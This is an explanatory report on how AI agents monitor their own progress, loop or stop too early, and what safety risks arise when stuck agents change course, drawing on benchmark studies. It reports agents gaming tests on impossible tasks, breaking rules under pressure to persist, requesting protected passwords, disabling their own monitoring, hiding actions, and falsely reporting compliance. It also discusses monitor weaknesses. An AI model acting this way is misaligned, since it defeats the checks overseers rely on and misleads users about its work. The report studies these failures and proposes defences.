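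In one history, the agent had clicked the same non-existent link three times. Its reasoning alternated between going to page 1 and page 2 of a list of orders, so the text changed while the action stayed the same. A detector that compares both thoughts and actions, like the one in OpenHands, would not count these steps as repeats.

Another model, o4-mini, judged the responses. It recorded a failure if the tested model repeated the action and showed no awareness of the repetition. The published rates combine results from the two stopping points.

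| Model | Repeated the action without noticing |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 34.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% |

Small differences in the table mean little, because o4-mini agreed with human judges on only about 76% of a sample from the whole benchmark. The histories came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-72B, so the models in the table were continuing another model's loop. They might be better or worse at noticing a loop that came from their own reasoning. All the models in the table date from 2024 or 2025.

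*MIRAGE-Bench* also tests the opposite mistake, stopping too soon. In these cases, a coding agent had just run a test whose output showed the bug was still there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet treated the bug as fixed, ended the task or did nothing useful in 18.5% of cases, and GPT-4o did so in 31.1%. In one run, an agent's own edit made its test script crash. The agent decided the crash was unrelated, deleted the script and submitted the patch.

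Researchers who classify agents' failures keep such mistakes separate from faulty plans. In *TRACE*, Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues analysed about 10,000 runs by seven models on four benchmarks. They divide failures into those of planning and action, those of monitoring, and those of evaluating the outcome, and link each type to a skill such as self-correction or keeping track of the current state. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) has separate categories for step loops, missed stops and premature stops. These failures need different remedies, because a loop detector can catch an agent that repeats itself, but only a check of the result can catch one that stops before fixing the bug.

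### How well agents estimate their own success

*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways an agent's estimates of its chances can go wrong. Calibration is how closely the estimates match actual success rates. If an agent is well calibrated, tasks it gives a 70% chance succeed about 70% of the time. Sensitivity is how well the estimates separate successes from failures. An agent that gives every task a 30% chance and succeeds on 30% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates are useless for deciding which run to stop.

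In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured both on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software issues. One agent worked on each task, and at several points another agent using the same model estimated the chance of success. The table shows the average estimates.

| Model | True success rate | At 25% of the run | At 50% | At 75% | After seeing the patch |
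|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Estimates fell by similar amounts during successful and failed runs, so the decline does not show a growing awareness of failure. A common measure of sensitivity is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Halfway through the run, Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate was only 10 points too high, but its sensitivity was 0.52. A harness that stopped runs with low estimates would have been almost as likely to stop a successful run as a failing one. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest mid-run sensitivity, at 0.64.

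The models had a sensitivity of 0.51 to 0.58 after seeing the finished patch, and did slightly better before any work had begun (0.53 to 0.64), though the differences could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one case, the estimate of success rose from 45% before the work to 82% after it, but the patch failed.

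Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual success from 42 to 30 percentage points for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 37 to 24 for Claude Opus 4.5. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the new prompt lowered the estimates for good and bad patches about equally. Rescaling that model's original estimates using past results, a standard statistical correction, reduced its gap to 1 point. This kind of correction can improve calibration, but it can't make the model better at telling good patches from bad ones.

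*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents were overconfident but that their estimates were still useful for ranking. How well agents can rank their own runs therefore seems to depend on the tasks and the method. The three models in the table are about a year old, and newer ones may judge their own work better.

### When another repair does more harm than good

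Many agents alternate between checking a solution and repairing it. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, turned the metareasoning rule into a formula for this case. Let b be the probability that the current solution is correct, α the probability that a repair fixes a wrong solution, and β the probability that a repair breaks a correct one. One more repair changes the chance of a correct solution by

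G = (1 − b)α − bβ.

This is positive as long as b is below α/(α + β). With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, for example, the agent should stop repairing once it is two-thirds sure that the solution is correct. Wu and colleagues measured a threshold of 95% in a favourable setting and 29% in a deliberately harsh one, where the prompt didn't suit the task.

They estimate b from eight separate yes-or-no checks by a language model, and the other quantities from earlier data. The table shows the share of GSM8K maths problems with a correct final answer. "Keep the best" is a fallback that replaces a solution only if the new one gets at least five more yes answers than the old one.

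| Model and setting | No repair | Five repairs | Stopping rule | Keep the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, favourable | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, harsh | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, harsh | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

In the second row, the rule avoided nearly all the damage, but its 2.2-point advantage over no repair could be due to chance. The rule failed in the third row because the Llama model's checks accepted correct and incorrect solutions at almost the same rate, which left no basis for estimating b. The fallback doesn't need this estimate and did nearly as well as no repair.

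Making a fixed number of repairs was unsafe even with a much more accurate checker. Five repairs in the harsh setting still reduced the share of correct answers from 72.7% to 9.7%. In a separate analysis of the harsh runs, most of the eight votes accepted the new solution in 24% of the cases where a repair had made a correct one wrong. These models are small and the harsh setting is artificial, so the size of the damage is weak evidence about current agents, but the formula applies to any agent that can break working code while trying to improve it.

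### Separating the work from the decisions about it

Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, describe the Meta-Reasoning Agent, which Meta's researchers presented in September 2026. It divides the job between workers, which write proofs or programs, and a controller, which decides what to do next. The controller uses the same model as the workers and goes through four stages in each cycle:

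1. Assess the workers' latest results and update a short account of the run.
2. Propose several possible next steps, without being told how much of the budget is left.
3. Evaluate which proposal is worth its cost under the remaining budget.
4. Dispatch workers with instructions and selected earlier results, or stop and submit an existing result.

Every result stays in a permanent store, so the controller can look up details missing from its short account. For comparison, Dahal and colleagues built a Direct Control Agent with the same workers, which chooses each action in a single model call with the full history in its context. Both agents were tested on ProgramBench, where they have to rebuild a program from its documentation and behaviour, and on three reasoning benchmarks. They could make up to 1,200 model calls per task on ProgramBench and up to 100 on the others. The table shows the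 scores in percent, first under direct control and then with meta-reasoning.

| Model | IMO ProofBench-Advanced (proofs) | ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | LongCoT-mini (long reasoning) | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7 → 91.3 | 77.5 → 84.2 | 53.5 → 62.7 | 46.9 → 48.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3 → 94.6 | 75.8 → 79.2 | 64.7 → 65.1 | 63.7 → 71.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.0 → 80.2 | 77.5 → 80.0 | 65.3 → 66.5 | 65.3 → 67.2 |

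OpenAI's Codex scored 58.0% on ProgramBench with GPT-5.5, and Claude Code scored 65.5% with Opus 4.8. Meta-reasoning improved all 12 scores, though some gains are small enough to be due to chance, especially on the proof benchmark, which has only 30 problems.

Much of the GPT-5.5 gain on ProgramBench may come from not stopping too soon. Direct control used only about 18% of its allowed calls there, while the Meta-Reasoning Agent used most of its allowance. But more calls don't necessarily help. With Opus 4.8, direct control doubled its calls as the budget grew from 400 to 1,200, but its score rose by only 2.6 points.

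The controller was also a better judge than the workers in several settings. On the proofs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the controller's verdicts had a sensitivity of 0.88 on the scale used above, compared with 0.55 for the workers' confidence. The difference was smaller for the other two models.

The extra deliberation can hurt performance. With a budget of 400 calls, Opus 4.8 scored 56.6% with meta-reasoning and 62.7% without it. On chess problems, the Meta-Reasoning Agent did worse than direct control, and a preliminary look at the runs suggested that repeated checking had made it abandon correct answers. The comparison changes the stages, the memory and the context length together, so it can't show which change produced the gains.

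### What self-monitoring requires

An agent needs a record that survives context compression. It has to include the best version so far, its score, the approaches already tried and the number of steps since the last improvement, c. The proof that a run ends uses this count. If c exists only in the context and a summary omits it, the agent may start counting again after every compression and never stop. A harness can avoid this by keeping c in a variable outside the context. The agent or harness also has to consult the record when it makes a decision, since just having a list of past actions didn't reduce looping in the CodeGym tests.

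The measure of progress must be something the agent can't change just by claiming to have made progress. An agent that misreads a failed test as a success will report progress in its summary, and its later decisions will rely on that report. The harness should run the tests itself and store the result. For research and other tasks without tests, it can at least check specific claims, such as whether a cited document exists and contains the quoted figure.

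The metareasoning and repair rules above depend on estimates of success, so those estimates need to be calibrated. The harness can correct them using a record of past estimates and outcomes on similar tasks. It should also measure their sensitivity before using them to stop individual runs. If sensitivity is close to 0.5, the corrected estimate is little more than the average success rate, which helps in deciding whether to give the agent this kind of task at all.

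A monitor helps most when its errors differ from the agent's. Suppose each misses 30% of faulty patches. If their errors are independent, both miss only 9%, but if they make the same errors, both miss 30% and the monitor adds nothing. Using a different company's model doesn't guarantee independence. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, three models predicted whether tasks would succeed before any work began. They agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When they had to look for bugs in finished patches, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those. A monitor with different evidence, such as the result of running the program, is probably safer than a different model reading the same text.

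Finally, the agent needs the authority to stop or ask for help, and it has to use that authority. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 64 command-line tasks that couldn't be completed as written. One task asked the agent to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 84.4% of the tasks, but it also stopped, gave the correct reason and avoided inventing a result in only 40.6%. Better detection alone would have done little for the other 43.8%, where the agent had already identified the obstacle.

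Optimising an agent only to stop on impossible tasks can make it worse at tasks it could complete. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues had a program search for changes to the harness that would increase correct stops, without retraining the model. On the command-line tasks used in the search, correct stops rose from 45.3% to 93.8%. A similar search on customer-service tasks for a shop produced changes that generalised badly. On 32 new tasks that couldn't be completed, correct stops stayed at 25.0%, while success on 32 new tasks that could be completed fell from 59.4% to 28.1%. A separate search that rewarded both correct stops and completed tasks kept success at 59.4% and produced 31.3% correct stops. With one run per task, that gain of two correct stops could be chance, but the drop in success from rewarding only stops is less likely to be. Tests of an agent's willingness to stop should therefore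 include tasks that it ought to finish.

### Self-monitoring or an outside monitor

An agent has information that an outside monitor may lack, such as why it is checking every 30 seconds for the result of a ten-minute computation. It has already read the files and can change its plan at the next step without running a second model. When it can't continue, often only the agent can explain what is missing.

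An outside monitor can judge progress without relying on the agent's earlier reasoning or trusting its summaries. If the monitor is ordinary code, it can also enforce a limit regardless of what the agent concludes. A second language model is less dependable than code. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 percentage points higher than other models' patches, but Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. The ratings were overconfident for every combination of rating model and patch-writing model.

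The Meta-Reasoning Agent falls between the two, since the same model does the work and judges it in separate contexts. Its results suggest that a separate role can improve judgement even without a different model. They also show that constant review can do more harm than good when the budget is small, so it makes sense to save reviews for important decisions, such as whether to abandon an approach or submit a result.

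The evidence favours dividing this job between the agent and the code that runs it. The code should track the budget, save the best version and count the steps since the last improvement, because it can do so exactly. The agent should be free to stop and ask for help at any time, but an outside check should decide whether the task is solved. If the web-shop agent goes 30 steps without a new best result, the harness could pause the run and send the user the test results and the agent's explanation of the obstacle. If the obstacle is that two tests contradict each other, the user can say which one is right.

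## Safety risks when a stuck agent changes course

A harness that pauses a stuck run and asks the user for help does little harm, because the agent does nothing until the user replies. Most other ways out of a loop make the agent do something new. In classical search, a bad move only wastes time, but an agent's new move may send a message, delete a file or spend money.

Escaping a loop can be more dangerous than staying in it. An agent that keeps rereading the same file is unproductive but harmless. Once a restart, a ban on repeating actions or a higher sampling temperature makes it try something else, it may find the right fix or a way around a rule.

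### How the risk adds up

Two illustrations with invented numbers show how trying new things can raise the risk. Suppose each varied retry has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harmful action, independently of the others. The chance of at least one harmful action in n retries is

1 − 0.999^n,

which is 2% for 20 retries and 18% for 200. An agent that repeats one harmless call 200 times adds no risk at all. The risk grows faster if the agent turns to more drastic ideas as the ordinary ones fail. If the chance starts at 1 in 1,000 and doubles after every 50 retries, 200 retries carry a 53% risk.

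The other illustration shows how banning failed routes can make an agent more likely to break a rule. An agent has 100 routes to its goal and is equally likely to choose any of them. Its instructions prohibit five, so its first choice has a 5% chance of breaking a rule. If it tries 90 permitted routes, they all fail, and the harness bans them, then five of the ten remaining routes are prohibited and its next choice has a 50% chance of breaking a rule.

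An agent that chose at random would rarely use up nearly all its permitted routes before trying a prohibited one. If no permitted route worked, it would reach its first prohibited route after about 17 tries on average with the ban and 20 without it. The ban therefore matters little early on, but it matters a lot for an agent that has kept to the rules until its permitted routes have nearly run out. A harness can avoid the problem by removing the prohibited routes too, if it can recognise them.

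### Cheating on impossible tasks

Researchers can test whether real agents turn to prohibited routes by giving them tasks with no honest solution. The web-shop agent faced such a task when two of its tests contradicted each other. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created hundreds of similar cases from existing programming benchmarks. They changed one expected result so that it conflicted with the written specification, or added a check that contradicted an existing one. The instructions told agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were wrong. An agent could pass only by cheating. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) applies the same reasoning to agents that set up software projects.

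On real software issues, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of the tasks with one changed result and 54% of those with contradictory tests. Some models mostly edited the tests. Others also wrote code that recognised a test and returned the answer needed to pass it. On short algorithm problems with one changed result, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time.

When agents could submit up to ten times and learn which tests had failed, their average cheating rate on the contradictory software tasks rose from 33% to 38%. This doesn't prove that failure changed the agents' choices, because extra submissions also gave them more chances to cheat successfully. But the comparison may also understate the effect of failure, since agents could run the tests themselves and may have failed several times before even a single submission.

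Agents cheated more on impossible versions of easier tasks than of harder ones, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the cheating. Shortcuts may also be harder to find in complicated code. The wording of the instructions affected cheating much more than the extra submissions did. On short problems with contradictory checks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the loosest instructions and 1% under the strictest. These models date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence of how often the newest models cheat.

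### What agents do when only outside help will work

An agent may also face a solvable task that it can't finish without help. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) placed obstacles in 102 software repair tasks, for example by making the folder with the faulty code read-only. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a limit of 80 steps per run. For each run, a set of rules identified the step at which the agent had seen enough to know it needed outside help.

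Of the runs with a lasting obstacle, 98.6% reached that point, after about 7.5 steps on average. The agents then made an average of 38.9 more tool calls, and about a third of the runs continued until the limit. The agents could have ended the run honestly at any time by submitting their work marked as unverified.

The researchers counted a request as unsafe if the agent tried to get protected passwords or weaken the tests, even if the system refused the request. When obstacles were lasting, every unsafe request they detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop. Some of this pattern is unsurprising, because about five-sixths of all calls came after that point.

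Agents made unsafe requests after that point in 3.89% of runs. With 38.9 further calls per run, that is about one such run per 1,000 calls, close to the invented figure in the first illustration. The rate varied widely between models. Gemini 3.5 Flash made unsafe requests in 18.0% of its runs, compared with about 4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Instructions to keep going

A common remedy for an agent that stops too soon is to tell it to continue. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested what this does when the agent can't finish without breaking a rule. The study ran 12 open models on 97 office scenarios, such as paying a grant that still lacks a signature. In the "persistence" condition, the instructions told the agent not to leave the task unfinished, and the harness sent it back to work up to six times when it stopped.

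Persistence raised the share of runs that broke a rule from 32.2% to 43.6% when the rule was in an internal document, and from 4.7% to 8.5% when the user had stated it. Almost all the agents that broke a document's rule under persistence had already seen the rule. In one run, Gemma 4 12B stopped twice and reported that the grant payment was waiting for a signature. After the second reminder to continue, it noted that an exception procedure was only for payments a bank had returned, but used it to release the money. When the user had stated the same rule, the model never paid, even after six reminders.

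The reminders explain only part of the increase. In half of the cases where an agent broke a rule only with persistence, it did so before the first reminder, so the initial instructions were enough. But a push to continue doesn't make rule-breaking inevitable. With persistence, gpt-oss-120b broke the document's rule in 89.7% of tasks, while GLM 5.3 broke it in 1.0%.

Long runs can weaken compliance even without such a push. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, had agents plan trips under a set of rules. The agents followed fewer rules when the researchers extended the runs beyond 50 steps or added random tool errors. Compliance fell more for the user's explicit requirements, such as a budget, than for common-sense ones.

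### An internal sign of repeated failure

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) offer one possible explanation for why a model cheats after failing. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters with each of 171 emotions and recorded its activations as it read them back. They subtracted the average activations across all emotions from the average for one emotion to get a pattern for that emotion. They could then measure how strongly the pattern appeared in the model's activations on other text, or add it to the activations to see how behaviour changed.

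Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a test on programming tasks with requirements no honest solution could meet. In one run, the model's internal "desperate" pattern grew stronger after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered a shortcut, and faded once the shortcut passed the tests. Across similar tasks, adding this pattern made the model cheat more, and adding the "calm" pattern made it cheat less. Sometimes the added "desperate" pattern increased cheating while the model's written reasoning stayed calm, so a monitor that reads only text could miss the warning signs.

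These experiments show that the pattern can cause cheating in one model, but not how much ordinary cheating it explains. The researchers stress that their results don't mean the model feels anything. They also found that the patterns mostly reflect the text the model is currently processing, not a lasting mood. Restarting the agent without its failed attempts in the context might therefore reduce cheating, but that is a guess.

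### Reports from outside these experiments

Developers have also reported agents that worked around obstacles in ordinary use. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluator METR, lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and 18 from METR's own tests. In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent exceeded its task and tried to hide what it had done.

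The catalogue can't show how common this behaviour is. METR chose the most interesting cases from its own tests, and the other cases include only what companies detected and disclosed. A company that publishes detailed reports will also appear more often than one that doesn't.

In October 2026, OpenAI said that two agents had weakened safety monitoring during their work, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation yet.

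### Acting first and noticing the problem later

A stuck agent does the most damage if it takes an irreversible step before it notices a reason not to. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents know when to hold back. They built 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks in simulated environments. In each pair, the agent should act on one task, but a single change to the other, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two records that disagree, gives it a reason to refuse or ask.

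An agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, the one where it should act and the one where it should hold back. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and the average was 45.7%. The models succeeded on 80.6% of the tasks where they should act but only 59.1% of those where they should hold back. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back than at acting.

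The agents were about as careful when an action would change something as when it would not. They refused or asked in 63.0% of the should-abstain tasks that involved such an action and 62.0% of those that involved only a request for information. In one task, the user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing this out. Such a cancellation may leave no way to complete the task, and LRTA*'s guarantee holds only if a goal stays reachable.

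In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have abstained, it either took the critical action and then claimed it hadn't, or gave an answer it should have withheld while claiming to refuse. This was the rarest kind of failure, but a user who reads only the final message would think nothing had happened.

Scores also varied by the kind of problem, averaging 61% when a tool was missing or broken but only 28% when pieces of evidence disagreed. In 74% of failures on problems that appeared only during the run, the agent had already seen the warning sign. As in the tests with blocked repairs, agents often had the information they needed but didn't act on it.

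### How restarts and compression can cause harm

A restart can repeat an action that should happen only once. Suppose the web-shop agent also has to refund 40 customers who paid postage by mistake. It refunds 12 and gets stuck on the next one, so the harness restarts it with an empty context. The new run starts at the top of the list and refunds the same 12 customers again, and restoring the original files won't reverse those payments.

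The harness can prevent duplicate refunds by keeping a log of completed refunds outside the agent's context. The payment system can also require a unique code for each refund and reject any code it has already processed. The second method also protects against loops, because it doesn't depend on the agent reading a log.

Restarts are also risky if the harness keeps restarting the agent until a check passes. Suppose a task is impossible, so honest runs always fail, but each independent run has a 5% chance of passing the check by cheating. Only a cheat can then end the series, and there is a 64% chance that the harness accepts one within 20 runs.

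Compressing an agent's history can remove a rule the user gave earlier. In an example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asks an agent to suggest emails to delete and adds, "Don't act until I tell you to." The agent obeys at first. The harness then compresses the history into a summary that omits the rule and describes the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user asks the agent to continue, it deletes ten emails without approval.

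Summaries seem especially likely to lose this kind of instruction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined real sessions between programmers and agents and found that compression dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can reread its code from disk, but a user's instruction may exist only in the conversation.

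Ordinary benchmarks can miss this loss. In the same work, models with very large context limits kept nearly the same task scores when the harness compressed their histories early. An agent that forgets an instruction to leave a folder alone may still finish the program. *Governance Decay* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier research on compression for measuring accuracy and speed but not whether safety rules survived.

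The risk of losing a rule grows with each compression. If each compression independently has a 95% chance of preserving a rule, the rule has about a 60% chance of surviving ten. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), Codex shows users a warning that several compressions can make the model less accurate.

A harness can avoid this by storing the user's rules separately and copying them word for word into every new context, including after a restart. This won't help if the model pays less attention to an old rule that is still in its context. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that training one model to remember its instructions made it follow them for longer.

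### Whether a loop can act as a brake

A stuck agent may do less harm than one that keeps finding new options. OpenAI reports that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, whereas a newer model, trained for long tasks, often kept looking for a way around it. The company paused internal use of that model until it had added safeguards. A loop could also limit harm by accident, because an agent repeating a harmless search isn't trying anything worse. A ban on repeats would remove that protection.

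However, OpenAI's account and the persistence experiments are about agents that stop, not agents that loop. None of these experiments removed an agent's loops and then counted its harmful actions. A model that stops sooner also isn't always safer. In the tests with blocked repairs, Kimi K2.5 used all its steps in more than 85% of runs with lasting obstacles and made unsafe requests in 3.3%, while GPT-5.6 Sol never used all its steps but made unsafe requests in 4.1%.

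Loops themselves also do harm. Each repeated call costs money, and the bill can keep growing if the harness's code doesn't limit the loop. If the call sends a payment reminder, a customer may receive 50. A looping agent can also look busy, so the user may not find out for hours that the task has failed.

A loop is also an unreliable way to keep an agent from doing harm. If the model chooses its tokens at random, the agent may leave the loop at any moment with all its tools still available. A step limit or a pause gives the same protection by design. The protection from a loop is therefore a poor reason to leave an agent looping, though losing it is a reason to restrict harmful actions before removing loops.

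### Safer ways to escape

Once a monitor signals that an agent is stuck, the harness can limit it to a fixed set of responses, such as rereading the task, running checks that change nothing, returning to a saved version or asking for help. In the illustration with 100 routes, this would keep the prohibited share at zero however many permitted routes failed. However, a list that is too short would block legitimate fixes.

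Technical limits work best when they cover every way to cheat. In *ImpossibleBench*, making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them, but agents could still pass by writing code tailored to each test. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero, but agents then solved fewer ordinary tasks because they no longer had the useful information in the tests.

The harness can also treat irreversible actions differently from the rest. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, 365 of the 541 tools only look something up or check it, and 176 change something. A harness could let a stuck agent keep using the lookup and checking tools but limit how often it uses the others. If each action that changes something has a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm, the total risk is 0.3% for three such actions and 18% for 200. Saved versions also help, but only with changes the harness can reverse.

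*Designing for Doubt* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues for a check before each risky call. The check blocks the call if the request is unclear, a fact is unconfirmed or the agent lacks authority. The agent must then ask a question, verify the fact within a limit, or hand the task over. This would block the flight cancellation only if the check detected the contradiction before the agent did.

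Human approval helps less if people give it automatically. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, also by Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), tested this on three tasks that agents couldn't complete without breaking a rule. Three open models broke a rule in 68.8% of runs when they were instructed to keep going with no user present. When a simulated user said they trusted the agent and told it to carry on, the rate was 65.3%. When the user asked why the agent had taken each step, the rate fell to 41.7%, close to the 38.9% without the instructions to keep going.

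OpenAI's monitor for long runs can pause a session and prompt the user to inspect it. If the alarm is false, the user can let the agent continue, so a pause is better than a forced restart when the monitor is imperfect.

The strongest evidence supports giving agents an easy way to ask for help. Chen, Zhao and colleagues gave agents a tool that ends the run and sends a person a description of the obstacle. They also gave the agents instructions on when to use it. The table compares runs with lasting obstacles, with and without the tool.

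| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average calls after enough evidence to stop | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that reached the limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request after that evidence | 3.89% | 0.68% |

Shorter runs explain only part of the improvement in safety. If runs with an unsafe request had still occurred at a rate of one per 1,000 calls, the last figure would have been about 1.75%. Giving agents an acceptable way out may make them less likely to try something unsafe, but the averages combine models that responded very differently.

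Zhong and colleagues gave agents working on impossible tasks a similar option, which was to flag a faulty task for a person. Cheating on the contradictory software tasks fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less. Permission to stop is therefore not enough for every model, as the earlier tests also suggested.

Some models need a reminder to ask for help. Qwen3-Coder-30B asked in only 19.7% of runs with lasting obstacles. Chen, Zhao and colleagues then had the harness point out the accumulated evidence and offer a partly completed help request. On a new set of tasks with lasting obstacles, this raised the share of runs with a request from 16.3% to 42.5%. A script removed the obstacle after each accepted request, and the share of tasks the agent repaired rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. The reminder had no clear effect on tasks without obstacles.

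An agent can ask for help too early. In ten runs with the tool, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, agents gave up on a temporary fault that would have cleared after two failed calls. If a fault might be temporary, the harness should therefore require a few harmless retries before a handover.

The person who takes over also needs an accurate account of the run. A language model judged 74.1% of the requests for help to contain enough information to act on. Most of the rest described the obstacle well but left out what the agent had already changed or tested. Some final reports are also false. *Unfinished-Bench* examined 20 runs in which Gemma 4 26B had broken a rule, and in 12 of them the model's report claimed that it had followed the rules. The harness should therefore attach its own log of what the agent did, including any messages sent, files deleted and money spent.
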